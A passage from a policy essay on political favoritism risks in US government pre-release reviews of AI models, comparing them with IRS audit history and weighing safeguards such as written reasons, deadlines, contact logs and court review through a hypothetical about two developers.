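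That article also answers the objection that security requires secrecy. It argues that officials should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but have no reason to withhold the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order is meant to protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. Publishing a deadline or a right of appeal would not interfere with either aim.

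The most serious objection is that weak review leaves a few private companies in charge of technology that could do enormous harm. Some people inside those companies share this worry. CBS News reports that more than 1,000 AI company employees asked the government in July to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days before the June 12 order that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." An article in War on the Rocks proposes that Congress create a new agency for AI security reviews because current methods are opaque and vulnerable to politics.

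Others think such an agency would make the problem worse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market research group, argues that any power to hold up a release will inevitably become a political tool for whoever governs next. It would rather have developers voluntarily share their models with CAISI a few weeks before release. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market group, told Semafor that the secret framework was likely to prove "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under President Biden.

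The history of the IRS supports the institute's warning that politicians will try to use such a power, but not its claim that they will inevitably succeed. Commissioner Walters refused to audit McGovern's supporters, and nobody has concluded from the Nixon years that the country should abandon tax audits. Voluntary sharing also did not prevent the events of 2026. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before its release, and CAISI's friendly relations with developers did not protect it from the White House. After 2013, however, fear of scandal made the IRS reluctant to enforce the limits on campaigning at all. A government afraid of being accused of bias could likewise approve every AI model it reviews.

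### Two developers and a telephone call

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, submit similar models to US reviewers on September 1. Both plan to release them to trusted partners on October 1. Birch's chief executive criticized the president in August. On September 10, a White House official calls the lead reviewer and asks, "Are we sure about Birch?" The reviewer orders more tests. Alder gets approval on September 15, but officials ask Birch to wait, and it is still waiting in November.

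The official may have wanted to punish Birch, or he may have seen intelligence that criminals had found a way around Birch's safeguards. Or the reviewer may have discovered a serious flaw on September 9 and would have ordered the tests even without the call. Outsiders would see the same thing in each case, and so would Birch, because it doesn't know about the call.

| Safeguard | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
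|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | Tests that Birch faced and Alder did not | Slow work on the agreed tests, or a stricter reading of the same score |
| Written reasons | Whether a specific flaw explains the delay | A real but minor flaw that serves as an excuse |
| Deadline | That Birch's review is late | A rushed approval for Alder, or an unfair refusal that arrives on time |
| Log of contacts | Who called, when and about which company | A private conversation, or a reviewer who guesses what the White House wants |
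| Ban on requests about a named company | The call, if the reviewer has a duty to report it | A hint that falls short of a request, or a description that happens to fit only Birch |
| Inspector with full access | Differences between the two files and the order of events | A motive that nobody wrote down |
| Court remedy | Internal documents and sworn testimony, if Birch sues | Favors to Alder, which has no reason to sue |

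The safeguards work better in combination. A log of the official's September 10 call would look suspicious even if the call made no difference, but dated test results would show whether the reviewer had found the flaw the day before. The law could also ban informal requests about named companies while letting officials submit security evidence in writing. An official with real intelligence could then still pass it on, but one who merely disliked Birch would have to invent a reason and sign it.

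Few of these protections exist in the United States today. The June order calls for classified criteria for which models are covered, but there is no published standard for clearing one. The order doesn't require reviewers to give written reasons. The 30-day limit restricts how early the government gets access to a model and doesn't require anyone to reach a decision. Birch could legally release its model on October 1 without approval, but after June 12 it would have to consider the risk of an export-control letter. The secret framework may contain more protections, but a developer that hasn't seen it can't rely on them.

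No public rule requires reviewers to log calls from the White House, and section 7217 protects only taxpayers. An official would risk prison by asking the IRS to audit Birch, but could ask the AI reviewers to delay Birch's model without breaking any comparable law.

Inspectors general at the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the NSA can examine their own agencies' part in a review. The White House has no inspector general, so none has authority over the office that made the call. An inspector general at the reviewer's agency could still find a record of the call in the file, if someone made one. No inspector general is known to have published a report on the framework, and the 2025 dismissals may have made them cautious.

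Courts offer the strongest existing protection, but it is uneven. In the supply chain case, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction within about a month of the government's action, far sooner than any court helped the groups in the IRS's queue. Anthropic had public orders to challenge and public insults to cite as evidence, while Birch would have neither. The June order gives developers no enforceable rights, so Birch would probably have to argue that officials had violated the Constitution, without knowing about the telephone call.

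Export controls are even harder to challenge in court, because Congress has exempted them from the general law that lets courts review agencies' decisions. Legion LegalTech, a customer that lost access to Fable, sued anyway on June 23, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the judge with nothing to decide.

Congress could fill some of these gaps. The Center for American Progress wants it to let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, should include the Constitution's protections for speech. The most useful of these for Birch would be a right to written reasons and a quick hearing, because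 it could then challenge the delay without first proving why it happened.
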